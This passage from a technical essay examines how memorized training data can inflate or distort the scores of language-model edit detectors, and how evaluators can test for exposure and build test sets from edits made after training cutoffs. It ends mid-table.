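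Comparing the two versions of one passage avoids most of this problem, because they share nearly all their vocabulary and subject matter:

preference = log p(new version) − log p(old version)

The text before the edit cancels out, so the result depends only on the changed words and the text after them. It is also far more sensitive than a score for the whole passage. In the earlier example, exposure made the word "shall" four times as probable but barely changed the perplexity of the whole passage. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models with planted training texts, includes a similar test, which counts an item as correct if the model gives the planted sentence a higher probability than a paraphrase of it.

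The preference needs a baseline, because one wording may be more natural. A model that had never seen the article on the Toyota Prius might assign a higher probability to "4.7 million" than to "5.264 million" because the number is rounder. A second model can provide the baseline. Suppose the tested model gives "shall" a probability of 0.6 and "may" 0.3, for odds of 2 to 1, while the second model gives them 0.2 and 0.5, for odds of 0.4 to 1. The tested model's odds for "shall" are then five times as high. This is evidence of exposure only if the second model has not seen the new text. Duan and colleagues found suitable comparison models hard to find, since most developers train on overlapping web data.

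The test can miss a model trained equally on both versions, which may show no preference, just like a model trained on neither. Adding a membership score for the whole passage doesn't reliably solve this. Duan and colleagues altered a tiny fraction of the tokens in texts from the training data, and the membership methods then labelled those texts as unseen, often more confidently than texts that really were unseen. A model may therefore have seen the old version of a section even if the amended version is labelled "unseen".

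Likelihood tests can still reveal heavy exposure. Ramos and colleagues computed the loss of several open models on the corrected files from five bug datasets and on files from 2024 repositories, which most of the models were unlikely to have seen. For codegen-multi, which was trained on data up to 2022, the loss on the new Java files was 5.6 times the loss on Defects4J. Llama 3.1 70B is much larger and was trained on far more data, but its loss on GitBug-Java was only 1.27 times its loss on Defects4J. New repositories may also differ from old ones in style, which could explain part of the gap for codegen-multi.

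Codegen-multi also had a low loss on SWE-bench Lite, which was published in 2023, after the model's training data ended. Ramos and colleagues explain that the benchmark's bug fixes date back as far as 2017, so the model could have learned them from the projects themselves, a case of derivative contamination. The study tested only corrected files, so it did not measure exposure to the versions before the fixes. It also dropped files that overlapped by more than 85%, which would remove one version from most revision pairs.

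Evaluators with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In residual-stream probing, they train a simple classifier to separate suspect texts from unseen ones using the residual stream, the set of values that each layer of the model reads and adds to. These values might contain traces of memorization even when the model's output shows none.

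In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) found no reliable evidence that probes can detect whether a model has seen a text. On WikiMIA, a classifier that used no information from the tested model separated seen from unseen texts with 86% accuracy, so Braun declined to draw any conclusion from probes on that set. Braun then ran a fairer test on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on a random part of a benchmark. There, a classifier using only the text was close to chance (51% accuracy), and Braun found no reliable signal with the probes, even in a model that had seen each item 50 times. One of the four comparisons initially looked significant (p = 0.0075), but it was for 7 copies rather than 50, and its p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the method's correction.

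Braun treats the null result as weak evidence because a more complex classifier might detect what a simple one missed. Using the method on revision pairs would also require a large set of pairs that the model has not seen but that otherwise resemble the suspect ones.

### Recall of the missing version or the change

Recall tests need only the model's text output. An evaluator can supply the start of a passage and see which version the model continues with, show one version and ask for the other, or name an edit and ask what it changed.

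OpenAI automated this kind of questioning in its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the real fix and the hidden tests. It prompted three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns each. It could change its approach between turns and write the first words of the other model's answer. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task the answer contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its prompts, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

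All three models reproduced parts of real edits:

- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced both the old and the new line of a change to Django's rules for usernames. Programmers had replaced the `$` at the end of a pattern with `\Z`, so that names ending in a line break no longer pass. The model also gave the correct line numbers.
- Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced four lines of code that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had deleted.
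- GPT-5.2 reproduced a new condition in Django's login code, including a check for a missing password. The prompt had mentioned only a missing username.

The Gemini example is a complete revision pair with a material edit. A detector built on that model could have relied partly on memory to judge the pair.

The audit shows that each model had seen some of the problems, but not how many, because OpenAI published no overall rate. OpenAI also ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, which allows a rough comparison. It found far fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. Persistent questioning alone is therefore not enough to make a model produce the right patch.

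Short edits are harder to test because they are easy to guess. If an evaluator shows a model the registrar's sentence with "may" and asks for the other version, "shall" is the obvious answer, and the model can copy the rest from the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often guessing succeeds even when the prompt contains no near-copy of the answer. They gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 10 tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen. Almost a quarter of the apparent recall rate was therefore due to the text being predictable.

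Their remedy is to give the model similar unseen texts, called controls, under the same conditions. If there are N controls, the p-value for a suspect text is:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose an evaluator invents 99 statutory sections that contain "may", asks the model for an amended version of each, and scores each section by the probability the model gives to "shall". If four of the invented sections score at least as high as the registrar's section, then p = 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05. A threshold of 0.05 limits the false alarm rate for each item, but a test set of 500 unseen pairs could still produce about 25 false alarms.

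The controls must exclude training texts and their near-duplicates, which Cooper and colleagues also count as seen because the model has learned their content. By that rule, a new version of an old Wikipedia article is a poor control even if the edit came after the training cutoff, because the model may have memorized everything around the change. Articles created after the cutoff are safer. Evaluators also have to score the changed words exactly, because a test that tolerates small differences can show that the model has seen some version of a page but not which one.

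Ramos and colleagues also tested recall by giving models the preceding code and checking whether the next five tokens they produced matched the file. Codegen-multi's tokens matched 82% of the time on Defects4J, but they also matched about 48% of the time on new repositories, because so much code follows common patterns.

### Attributing a passage to a version

In a version-attribution test, the model sees one version of a text and has to name its source. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test in TALD-Bench, a benchmark built from 51,956 Chinese court judgments. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still apply the older law to many earlier events. The test has 50 questions, 25 with an old provision and 25 with a new one. Each asks whether the provision comes from the Civil Code or a named earlier statute,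 without showing the other version. The nine models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.88 and 1.00. Guessing would score 0.50.

These scores don't show that the models remembered the text. The annotators chose major substantive changes that a reader could identify from the content. For example, the old Succession Law lets the descendants of a dead child inherit in that child's place, and the Civil Code extends this right to the children of a dead brother or sister. A model that had seen only a news report on the reform could label both provisions correctly. When a change added distinctive content, the sampling also favoured the longer Civil Code version, so a model could often be right by choosing "new" for the more generous or detailed rule.

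The accuracy is good evidence that the models had learned about the reform, but weak evidence that they had memorized either wording. Both kinds of exposure matter for a detector. A model can also infer a law's date from its style or generosity, though, and an evaluator should not mistake that skill for exposure.

Cosmetic edits would test memory more strictly. If an amendment to the Civil Code only reworded a provision, the legal content would give no clue, so a score well above chance would have to come from the wording or from general drafting style. Invented rewordings could then show how much style alone contributes. An evaluator could also ask about amendments made after the training cutoff, where a model can rely only on inference.

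Huang and colleagues also tested whether the same models could apply the versions they recognized. They asked which provisions governed real disputes and scored the overlap between each model's choices and the court's. All nine scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. Most errors came from applying the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed. A reminder to consider when the events happened raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from below 0.15 to about 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 0.02 to just over 0.1. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models had the knowledge but failed to apply it. An evaluator therefore cannot infer from a high attribution score how much a detector relies on what it knows about the two versions.

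### Memory across near-duplicates

All these tests are harder to interpret when a page has many versions, because training on one version also strengthens a model's memorization of the others. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured this effect with artificial text. They generated 100 sequences of 100 tokens each and inserted each sequence ten times into a different book. In some runs the ten copies were identical, and in others nine of the ten had some tokens replaced, at positions chosen separately for each copy. They further trained CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the books and then tested whether its loss could separate the original sequences from 100 new ones.

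| What the training text contained | AUC for the original sequence |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.68 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.87 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |

Nine altered copies with four changes each raised the AUC about 90% as much as nine exact copies did. Altered copies still raised the AUC when a third of their tokens were replaced. Spreading the four changes evenly through the sequence cut the longest run shared by any two copies to about 41 tokens. Deduplication that removes repeated runs of 50 tokens would miss these copies, yet the AUC was still 0.86.

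Suppose a crawl collected ten versions of the registrar's page, seven with "may" and three with "shall". For the words that never changed, training on these versions should have nearly the same effect as training on ten copies of one page. The model may then reproduce the section fluently and score as "exposed" on either version, although the training data contains seven examples of "may" and three of "shall". An evaluator who counted only exact copies of the new version would find three and underestimate how well the model had learned the page.

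Near-duplicates of this kind are common. Shilov and colleagues sampled 100-token sequences that each appeared at least 32 times in the Pile. Almost 30% of them also had a near-duplicate that differed in no more than four tokens. For one in ten, near-duplicates outnumbered exact copies.

The experiment used a small model and further training instead of pretraining, and it changed different tokens in each copy. In a real revision history, an edit usually stays in all later versions, so both the old and the new wording may repeat many times. Real histories would make a better test, and *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already suggested using versions of Wikipedia articles to study memory of reworded text.

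### Why a failed recall test does not clear a model

A model that has seen the missing version may still fail to produce it if the prompt is too short. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested a model with 6 billion parameters on sequences from its training data, including many that the data repeated often. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 33% of cases when given 50 tokens of context, and in 65% when given 450. A single section of a statute is often no longer than 50 tokens, so an evaluator should include the surrounding sections in the prompt.

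Models also differ in how much they retain. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) finds that models of similar size from different developers had memorized very different amounts of the same book, even when all of them had almost certainly trained on it. A failed test can therefore result from how the model was trained, even if the revision pair was in its data.

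Strict scoring also causes misses. In one of the files that Ramos and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 predicted the right code but put a line break in a different place, so it failed the five-token test. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), GPT-3 and PaLM often continued famous texts from memory even when the prompt was entirely in lower case or had doubled spaces. Evaluators can ignore spacing and capital letters when scoring an answer, unless the edit itself changed them.

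A model can hold traces of a text that it will practically never produce. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to 50-token passages from books it had probably seen with those it gave to passages from a matched unseen book. In some cases, a probability of just 10⁻²⁷ was too high for ordinary predictability to explain. A recall test would miss such a passage because the model would not produce it in any realistic number of attempts.

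Such traces may be enough to affect a detector's answer, because the prompt already contains both versions. Even if the detector failed every recall test, assigning a slightly higher probability to one wording could change its answer on the registrar's section.

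## How remembered text changes a detector's verdict

Exposure affects a detector's score only if memorized text changes the model's answer. The model may recall a remark that reveals the label, recognize the later version and guess from that, or use memorized information about what a well-known edit led to. Each of these usually raises the score. The model may also answer from memorized text instead of the text in the prompt, which usually lowers the score. No published study appears to have separated these effects for edit detection, so the evidence comes from studies of legal questions, reading tests and citation checks.

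### Memory that supplies the answer

Remembered commentary changes a verdict most directly, because a detector that remembers a remark on the edit doesn't need to compare the two texts. This raises the detector's score whenever the remark agrees with the test's label, even if the label is wrong. Suppose a commit has the message "tidy up" but changes what the program does. If the testers took their label from the message, a detector that remembers the message gains a point for a wrong answer, while one that reads the code carefully loses a point. If they labelled the commit by hand, the detector that relies on the message loses a point.

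Recognizing the later version helps less directly, because the order of two versions doesn't determine whether the edit was material, and most prompts give the order anyway. However, a model is more likely to recognize both versions of an edit that people discussed, and people probably discuss material edits more. Suppose half the pairs in a test are material, and the model recognizes both versions in 40% of the material pairs and 10% of the cosmetic ones. Answering MATERIAL for every pair it recognizes would then be right 80% of the time. On a test made mostly of cosmetic edits to famous statutes, answering this way would lower the score.

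A change in German tenancy law shows how knowing the consequences of an edit can help. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes section 574b of the German Civil Code, under which a tenant's objection to a termination had to be "in writing" until the end of 2024 and has only had to be in "text form" since January 2025. In German law, written form requires a handwritten signature and text form does not, so the edit lets tenants object by email, though a lay reader could easily take it for a cosmetic change.

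A detector could answer MATERIAL here by using the meanings of the two terms, a skill that a legal test should measure. It could also give that answer because its pretraining data included the fact that tenants may now use email. Testing it on an invented statute with the same change of wording would distinguish between these explanations, because only the meanings of the terms would help there.

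A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how the detector reached it. Prior and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.1 115 questions about German amendments that took effect after its training cutoff, without supplying the statutes. It reached the right outcome on 40% of them, but its legal reasoning was fully correct on none. They attribute this gap to the yes-or-no form of many questions. Evaluators can also ask a detector to state what the edit changed and score that answer, although a model may give a remembered note as its reason.

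### Reading the remembered text instead of the supplied text

In *BLT*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested whether a model's memory of a text interferes with reading it. They used the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, which is on many public websites. They gave models one or more sections of the Code with a small but meaningful change to one subsection, and asked for the exact text of that subsection, so the correct answer was the changed text. If the subsection contained a number, their program usually raised or lowered it by one. Otherwise it changed a cross-reference, swapped "and" with "or", or swapped "shall" with "may". If none of these was possible, it added an exception at the start.

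In 1,000 prompts, Claude 2.1 returned the original text 17 times, GPT-4-turbo 44 times and Google's chat-bison 4 times. GPT-4o, which a 2024 revision of the paper covers, did so 10 times. Blair-Stanek and colleagues presume that these models relied on the text they had seen in training, so a lawyer who pasted in a new law could get an answer based on the old one.

Memory may not explain every case. The original wording is sometimes more natural (a 30-day limit is more common than a 31-day one), and a model can slip toward natural wording in a text it has never seen. Making the same changes to invented statutes would show how often this happens, but the experiment changed only the real Code. Other errors were also more common than reverting to the original. In a separate run of 100 prompts, GPT-4-turbo gave the changed text 77 times, the original 7 times, and other wrong answers 16 times.

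A detector that made this mistake on the registrar's section would read "shall" as "may", see two identical sentences and answer COSMETIC. The mistake mainly lowers accuracy on material edits, because confusing two versions with the same meaning rarely changes the verdict. If half the items are material and the detector makes the mistake at GPT-4-turbo's rate of 4.4%, it loses at most 2.2 percentage points of accuracy. At Claude 2.1's rate, it loses less than one point. The actual loss could be smaller, because a detector sees both versions side by side.

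Memory of a third version can also cause false alarms. Suppose a test pair shows a 2010 renumbering of section 12. Both versions use "may", but the model has memorized a later version that uses "shall". The model may read the new duty into the second version and answer MATERIAL.

The changed text in *BLT* was new, so memorisation could give an advantage only to the original. With a real revision history, a model may have memorised several versions, and it is hard to predict which will benefit most. Many models fit years-old versions of Wikipedia best, but the models that Huang and colleagues tested tended to favour newer law. Prior and colleagues found a significant advantage for recent questions only when models searched the web.

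### Evidence from current models

No one appears to have published a direct repeat of the *BLT* experiment on current models. The nearest test is in *MemoReason*, by Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), who took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, prepared 12 questions on each, and made ten versions of every article with invented names, dates and numbers. A model that answered from memory instead of from the page would give the real fact.

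The models rarely answered with the real fact. On questions that required some reasoning and whose answers had changed, it made up between 1.0% and 3.2% of each model's wrong answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that was six or seven answers out of 325. The rates in *BLT* are shares of all prompts, including those answered correctly, so the newer models made this kind of mistake much less often than the models in *BLT*. The tasks differ, though, since the newer models answered questions about a page and those in *BLT* copied out one subsection.

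All nine models still did worse on the invented articles, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points on the same kind of question. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps models reason about a text even when they don't copy remembered facts, though invented names may also be harder to work with. More reasoning did not remove the gap. For GPT-OSS-20B, the overall gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 at medium and high effort. If familiarity with a page also helps a detector judge edits, it could inflate the detector's score even when the detector doesn't recall the edit or its label.

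Another experiment replaced only some of an article's details with invented ones. Accuracy fell as the share of invented details rose toward half, then partly recovered as the article became fully invented, so a mixture of real and invented facts was harder than a fully invented article. Altering one detail of a famous article to make a test pair also produces a mixture of this kind.

Other studies differ on how often models disregard the text they are given. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that models often fall back on stored knowledge when a prompt asks them to assume something that contradicts it, though part of its evidence comes from a deliberately simple artificial setting. Vals AI's *CaseLaw v2*, a test on Canadian court cases, found that models often relied on general knowledge when told to use the document. Vals AI says that licences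 keep such cases out of training data, so the models were probably relying more on general legal knowledge than on memory of the documents.

A study of Thai law provides evidence that models use the text they are given. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models either the current text of amended sections or the text in force when the dispute arose. The models agreed with the court in 57.6% of answers with the current text and 59.2% with the older text. Among the answers that agreed, the average quality score was 4.83 out of 10 with the current text and 5.12 with the older text. Models that ignored the supplied text would have scored the same with both versions. But few of the open-weight models could recall Thai law at all, so they had little remembered text to conflict with what they were given.

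German law is probably better represented in training data. When Prior and colleagues added a search step that retrieved statutes by date, the share of ChatGPT-5.1's answers that got a perfect mark for applying the right version rose from 14% to about 74%. Some of the remaining errors may have come from retrieving the wrong sections, so they don't measure how often remembered text overrode the retrieved statute.

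### Withholding what an honest detector needs

An evaluator can test how well a detector performs from memory alone by removing the text it should be comparing. Two of the checks in the table do this, and the third hides the names and numbers that might trigger memory.

| Check | What the detector receives | Result without memory | Other causes of a suspicious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | The name and date of the amendment to section 12 | No better than guessing | Some kinds of text mostly receive one kind of edit |
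| One version only | The "shall" text alone | No better than guessing | Traces of editing, such as a section numbered 12A |
| Identifiers masked | Both versions, with names and section numbers replaced | About the same score as before | The mask hides part of the edit or makes the text odd |

"Guessing" here means always giving the more common answer. If 70% of the items are material, a detector that sees only titles can score 70% by always answering MATERIAL. Running the same check on edits the model cannot have seen would show how much the other causes contribute.

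Memory inflates a detector's accuracy only through remembered items it would otherwise have misjudged, so the inflation can differ from the amount by which its title-only score exceeds guessing. Suppose half the items are material and a detector scores 60% from titles alone. If it has memorized some labels and guesses the rest, it must have memorized 20% of them (20% + half of 80% = 60%). If it would have judged 75% of those items correctly by reading, memory corrects the other 25%, and the inflation is 0.20 × 25% = 5 percentage points. This assumes that the detector recalls the same labels when given the full text. It may recall more, since a longer prompt can trigger memories that a title does not.

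### Checking citations without the documents

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) ran checks of this kind on a related task. They asked judges (language models that check other models' answers) whether an answer cited an RFC that a newer one had replaced. RFCs are the numbered technical standards that define how the internet works, and their publisher keeps a list of replacements.

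Each faulty answer cited a standard that had already been replaced by the question's date. A matching "date control" paired the same answer with an earlier question date, when the standard was still current. In a pilot, Shah and colleagues tested six judges with both documents, once with the document numbers visible and once masked. They also tested four of the six with the citation alone. They counted a fault as caught only if the judge's stated reason was that the standard had been replaced. The table shows the percentage of faults caught minus the percentage of date controls in which the judge wrongly labeled the standard as replaced or not yet published.

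| Judge | Citation only | Both texts, numbers masked | Both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +46 | +83 | +92 |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | +92 | +96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +21 | +75 | +71 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +12 | +62 | +67 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | not reported | +54 | +67 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −38 | −19 | −2 |

Most judges saw 24 replacements, so one item is worth about 4 points (Qwen saw 48). Shah and colleagues were studying how judges use records of amendments, so treating the pilot as a test of memory is an inference. From the citation alone, Gemini objected to all 24 faulty answers and gave the right reason for 11. That is 46%, so its score implies that it passed every date control. The prompt contained no newer document, so Gemini must have caught these errors from stored knowledge or by guessing.

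The date controls rule out a crude guess that every old standard is obsolete, but not a guess based on age. A judge that treats a 2011 standard as probably obsolete by 2026 but still valid in 2012 would catch many faults and pass most date controls. Old standards that nobody had replaced would expose this strategy. The pilot included none, and the main experiment included some but did not repeat the citation-only check.

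Claude's score rose only from +21 to +25, a difference of one item, when it received the text of the cited standard. It reached +71 when Claude also received the newer document. Most of Claude's success therefore depended on seeing the newer document, which a judge needs if it isn't relying on remembered text.

Masking the document numbers made little difference to the strongest judges. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 20 and GPT-5.5's from 23 to 22, while Claude's rose from 19 to 20. GPT-OSS lost 3 of its 16 catches. The strongest judges therefore didn't need the numbers, but they could still have recognized a standard from its wording.

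With both texts, Qwen caught 42 of 48 faults, close to the rate of the best judges, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. Without the controls, its tendency to reject old citations would have looked like an ability to detect faults.

Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, masked identifiers on a larger scale, using a test with 5,314 items. For each item, a model chooses which of five summaries states the ruling of a cited American court case. Arvin used a smaller model to replace every case name and citation with an invented one. GPT-4o's F1 score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. Arvin takes this as evidence, though not proof, against memorization.

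The result shows that GPT-4o didn't depend heavily on case names. But the replacements changed only about 10% of a typical prompt, and GPT-4o could still have recalled memorized text from the rest. It is also unclear how many answers changed because the names were missing, since models sometimes change their answers after harmless rewording.

Masking is harder with revision pairs because the identifier may be part of the edit. In the cosmetic version of the registrar's example, only the section number changes. If a mask replaced 12 and 14 with the same invented number, the two versions would be identical. If it replaced them with unrelated numbers and missed a cross-reference, the cosmetic edit could become material. Evaluators therefore need to apply the same replacement table to both versions and then check that each label is still correct.

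### How a small pull becomes a large gain

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give a simple model of what helpful memory does to a probability. They developed it for tests in which a language model forecasts events that have already happened, but it also fits a detector that reports how likely an edit is to be material. Let Y be 1 if the edit is material and 0 if it is cosmetic. Let p_honest be the probability of MATERIAL that the detector would give without exposure. Memory then moves the probability part of the way to the truth:

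p = (1 − w) × p_honest + w × Y

The weight w is the fraction of the way that memory moves the detector's verdict toward the correct answer. At 0 memory has no effect, and at 1 the verdict is the correct answer.

The model measures error by squared loss, (p − Y)². Call the loss without exposure b0. The pull multiplies the distance from the truth by (1 − w), so it multiplies the loss by (1 − w)², and memory saves:

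b0 − (1 − w)² × b0 = b0 × w(2 − w)

Suppose a detector that doesn't remember the registrar's edit gives it a probability of 0.4 of being material. With w = 0.5, the probability rises to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. The verdict changes from COSMETIC to MATERIAL, and the loss falls from 0.36 to 0.09. Moving the probability halfway to the truth removes three quarters of the loss because the loss is the square of the error, so the first part of the move reduces it most. A weight of 0.3 would remove 51% of the loss.

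The saving also grows with b0, so memory inflates hard items most. The table shows three material edits with the same weight of 0.5.

| Honest probability of MATERIAL | Probability with memory | Loss without memory | Loss with memory | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.2025 | 0.6075 |

Memory can reduce the detector's error on the first edit by at most 0.01, because the detector already judges that edit almost perfectly. The third edit looks cosmetic but isn't, and there the same weight on memory, w, reduces the error by 81 times as much. If the training data held nothing useful about an obscure edit, w is zero, and memory doesn't help however hard the edit is to judge. Scores should be most inflated on edits that look harmless and that many people have explained in public, such as the change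 to "text form" in German tenancy law. For this reason, Zhang and Stadie consider an average rate of contamination the wrong thing to measure.

The formula applies to squared loss, not accuracy. A detector that answers MATERIAL above 0.5 needs a weight of just over 0.17 to correct the edit at 0.4, but more than 0.44 to correct the one at 0.1. Weak memory therefore raises accuracy mainly on near misses. A weight of 0.3 moves the edit at 0.1 to 0.37, which cuts its loss by about half but leaves the verdict at COSMETIC, so accuracy alone would not show the change.

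### When memory misleads

Zhang and Stadie state that the model allows only weights between 0 and 1, which rules out memory moving a detector's score away from the truth. But this can happen when a detector reads remembered text in place of the supplied text. Suppose a detector would give the registrar's edit 0.6 without memory, but memory of the "may" text lowers this to 0.3. The loss rises from 0.16 to 0.49, and the model would need a weight of −0.75 to fit these scores.

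Recognizing a famous passage breaks the assumption in another way, because it pulls the detector toward MATERIAL whether or not the edit is material. On a material edit, the formula still holds. But if the edit is a cosmetic renumbering to which the detector would otherwise give a probability of 0.3, moving halfway to MATERIAL raises the probability to 0.65 and the loss from 0.09 to 0.42. The effect on the whole test depends on how many of the recognized edits are material.

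A wrong or incomplete remark can also mislead a detector. Shah and colleagues measured a similar effect in their main experiment, though the remark was in the prompt and not in memory. They deleted half the replacements from a record of amendments, then gave judges both standards and a line from that record. For a deleted replacement, the line listed the old standard as "in force". On the 24 affected faults, Gemini's catches fell from 23 to 1, GPT-5.5's from 23 to 9 and Claude's from 17 to 9, even though the texts had not changed. When they labelled the line an unverified note, Gemini caught 18 and GPT-5.5 caught all 24.

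A short statement in the prompt can therefore outweigh a comparison the judge can make. If a remembered release note has the same effect, a detector that recalls "formatting changes only" could miss a material edit it would otherwise have caught. Nobody appears to have tested this, and a remembered note may influence the detector less than one in the prompt.

Even when memory helps, using one weight for every item is only an approximation. In an experiment with planted answers, the formula overstated the inflation on the hardest fifth of questions. An evaluator also cannot work out the weight from the detector's output. If the detector gives a material edit a probability of 0.7, it might have given 0.4 without exposure and have a memory weight of 0.5, but the output fits equally well with a detector that would have given 0.7 anyway and has no memory of the edit. Telling these cases apart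 requires an outside estimate of what the detector would have answered without exposure.

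## Test sets built from edits made after the training cutoff

A temporal holdout is a test set made only of edits dated after the detector's training cutoff. The detector cannot have memorized an edit that nobody had made or discussed by then, so its score on the holdout estimates how it performs without exposure to the test data. The estimate is less reliable for revision histories, because a new edit usually changes an old text that the detector may have seen in training.

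### Building the set

*HelloFresh* shows how to build a temporal holdout from Wikipedia. It tests whether models can tell if editors accepted an edit, but most of its procedure also applies to testing whether they can tell if an edit was material.

Evaluators should first establish the training cutoff of every model being compared, because all the models need the same items and each item must be later than the latest cutoff. *HelloFresh* tested five models on edits from the last two weeks of February and the first two weeks of March 2024. Adding one newer model can make a whole set unusable. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in forecasting tests, where the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs and so the fewest usable questions. Of its nine models, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (cutoff April 2024) could be tested on a question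 settled in autumn 2024, but DeepSeek-R1 (cutoff January 2025) could not. Evaluators should also record the exact version of each model, since a company can update a hosted model without changing its name.

Next, the evaluator collects later edits. *HelloFresh* took the previous month's changes from Wikipedia's public interface and kept only those where the edited text was longer than 50 characters, to discard small edits. A test of detectors needs those small edits, because changing a few characters can change the meaning, as when "may" becomes "shall" in the registrar's section or 4.7 million becomes 5.264 million in the article on the Prius.

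The labels then need time to settle. *HelloFresh* accepts an edit only if the paragraph stays unchanged through N further edits to other parts of the article:

N = 2 + L/10

Here L is the number of paragraphs in the article, so an article of 200 paragraphs needs 22 further edits. An edit counts as rejected if another user reverted it and the paragraph then stayed unchanged for equally long. *HelloFresh* discards all other edits and draws equal numbers of accepted and rejected edits for each of the four weeks, about 4,000 in total. Its developers chose the formula by trying values and inspecting the results, and they warn that it can mislead on articles that nobody maintains. The formula also favours frequently edited articles, which probably have the most copies in training data.

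Judging whether an edit is material or cosmetic doesn't require this wait, but waiting is still a useful filter because editors often correct or finish a change soon after making it.

The fourth step removes reverted and copied text. A revert made yesterday can restore ten-year-old wording, so the "new" version may be in the training data. *HelloFresh* needs reverted edits as its rejected examples, but a test of detectors should drop any pair whose new version matches an earlier version of the page. Editors also paste in sentences from press releases and other articles, and programmers paste in code from libraries. Searching for the distinctive words of each new version can show whether they appeared elsewhere before the cutoff.

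Test sets also need to exclude commentary inside the text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025) deleted the comments from their before-and-after pairs of functions, partly because a comment can describe the flaw the model is supposed to find.

Fifth, the evaluator blocks retrieval of the answer. *HelloFresh* tested all its models with and without web search, and excluded from the search every page from Wikipedia and from X, the social network that supplies the other half of the test. Its developers acknowledge that other sites may repeat what Wikipedia says, but they consider this a minor problem because the models still made many mistakes. That is weak evidence, because extra text worsened GPT-3.5's performance, which could have hidden any benefit from leaked answers. Search results lowered its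 F1 score on Wikipedia edits by 7.3%, and text on unrelated topics lowered it by 22.2%.

Limiting a search to pages from before a certain date is not reliable either. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave two models search results with a strict date limit and measured the share of the models' claims that relied on later information. The share was higher with search than without it in four of six comparisons. When one model predicted athletes' salaries, the share rose from 8.1% to 18.2% because the search returned contract details published after the limit. A detector already has both texts in its prompt, so the simplest solution is to give it no search tool.

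Finally, the set needs regular replacement because published tests reach later models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes base models (models that have had only the main stage of training) that continue past their answer and write out other questions from the same test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a public coding test from 2021, together with their reference solutions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. *HelloFresh* describes a plan to publish new items every quarter and hold back their labels until the next quarter. Anyone can work out those labels from Wikipedia's public history, but annotators' judgments of whether an edit is material or cosmetic could stay private.

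New items are useful only if scores remain comparable from one set to the next. In *HelloFresh*, the models ranked in largely the same order in all four weeks, though their scores changed a lot with the wording of the prompt. An evaluator who replaces the items should therefore keep the prompt the same.

### When the old version is still exposed

Suppose a legislature changes "may" to "shall" in a statute's section on the registrar a month after a model's training cutoff. The amended text is not in the model's training data, but dozens of copies of the old text may be. Using edits made after the cutoff therefore prevents contamination only for the new version of each passage.

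One-sided exposure of this kind could move the score in either direction. If the detector reads the remembered "may" in place of the printed "shall", as models sometimes did in the *BLT* experiment, it will miss the edit. But models reason better about familiar pages, which could raise the score. The detector might also lean toward MATERIAL on a cosmetic edit merely because the new wording is unfamiliar. Nobody appears to have measured any of these effects on a temporal holdout of edits.

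Testing on edits made after the training cutoff can remove contamination that raises a detector's score but leave contamination that lowers it. *ANVIL* (2024) finds security flaws by looking for lines of code that differ from what a language model would have written. A model trained on the repaired code could reproduce the repair, which would make the flawed line stand out and inflate the score. To check for this, *ANVIL* reports a second test on 147 flawed functions from 2024, with similar accuracy. But many of those functions were probably public before their flaws became known. If the model had memorized a flawed line, it would predict that line, and the method would miss the flaw.

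Documents created after the cutoff avoid this problem. If someone starts a Wikipedia article in March and another editor changes it in May, neither version is in training data that ended in January.

| Revision pair | What the model may have seen | Main drawback |
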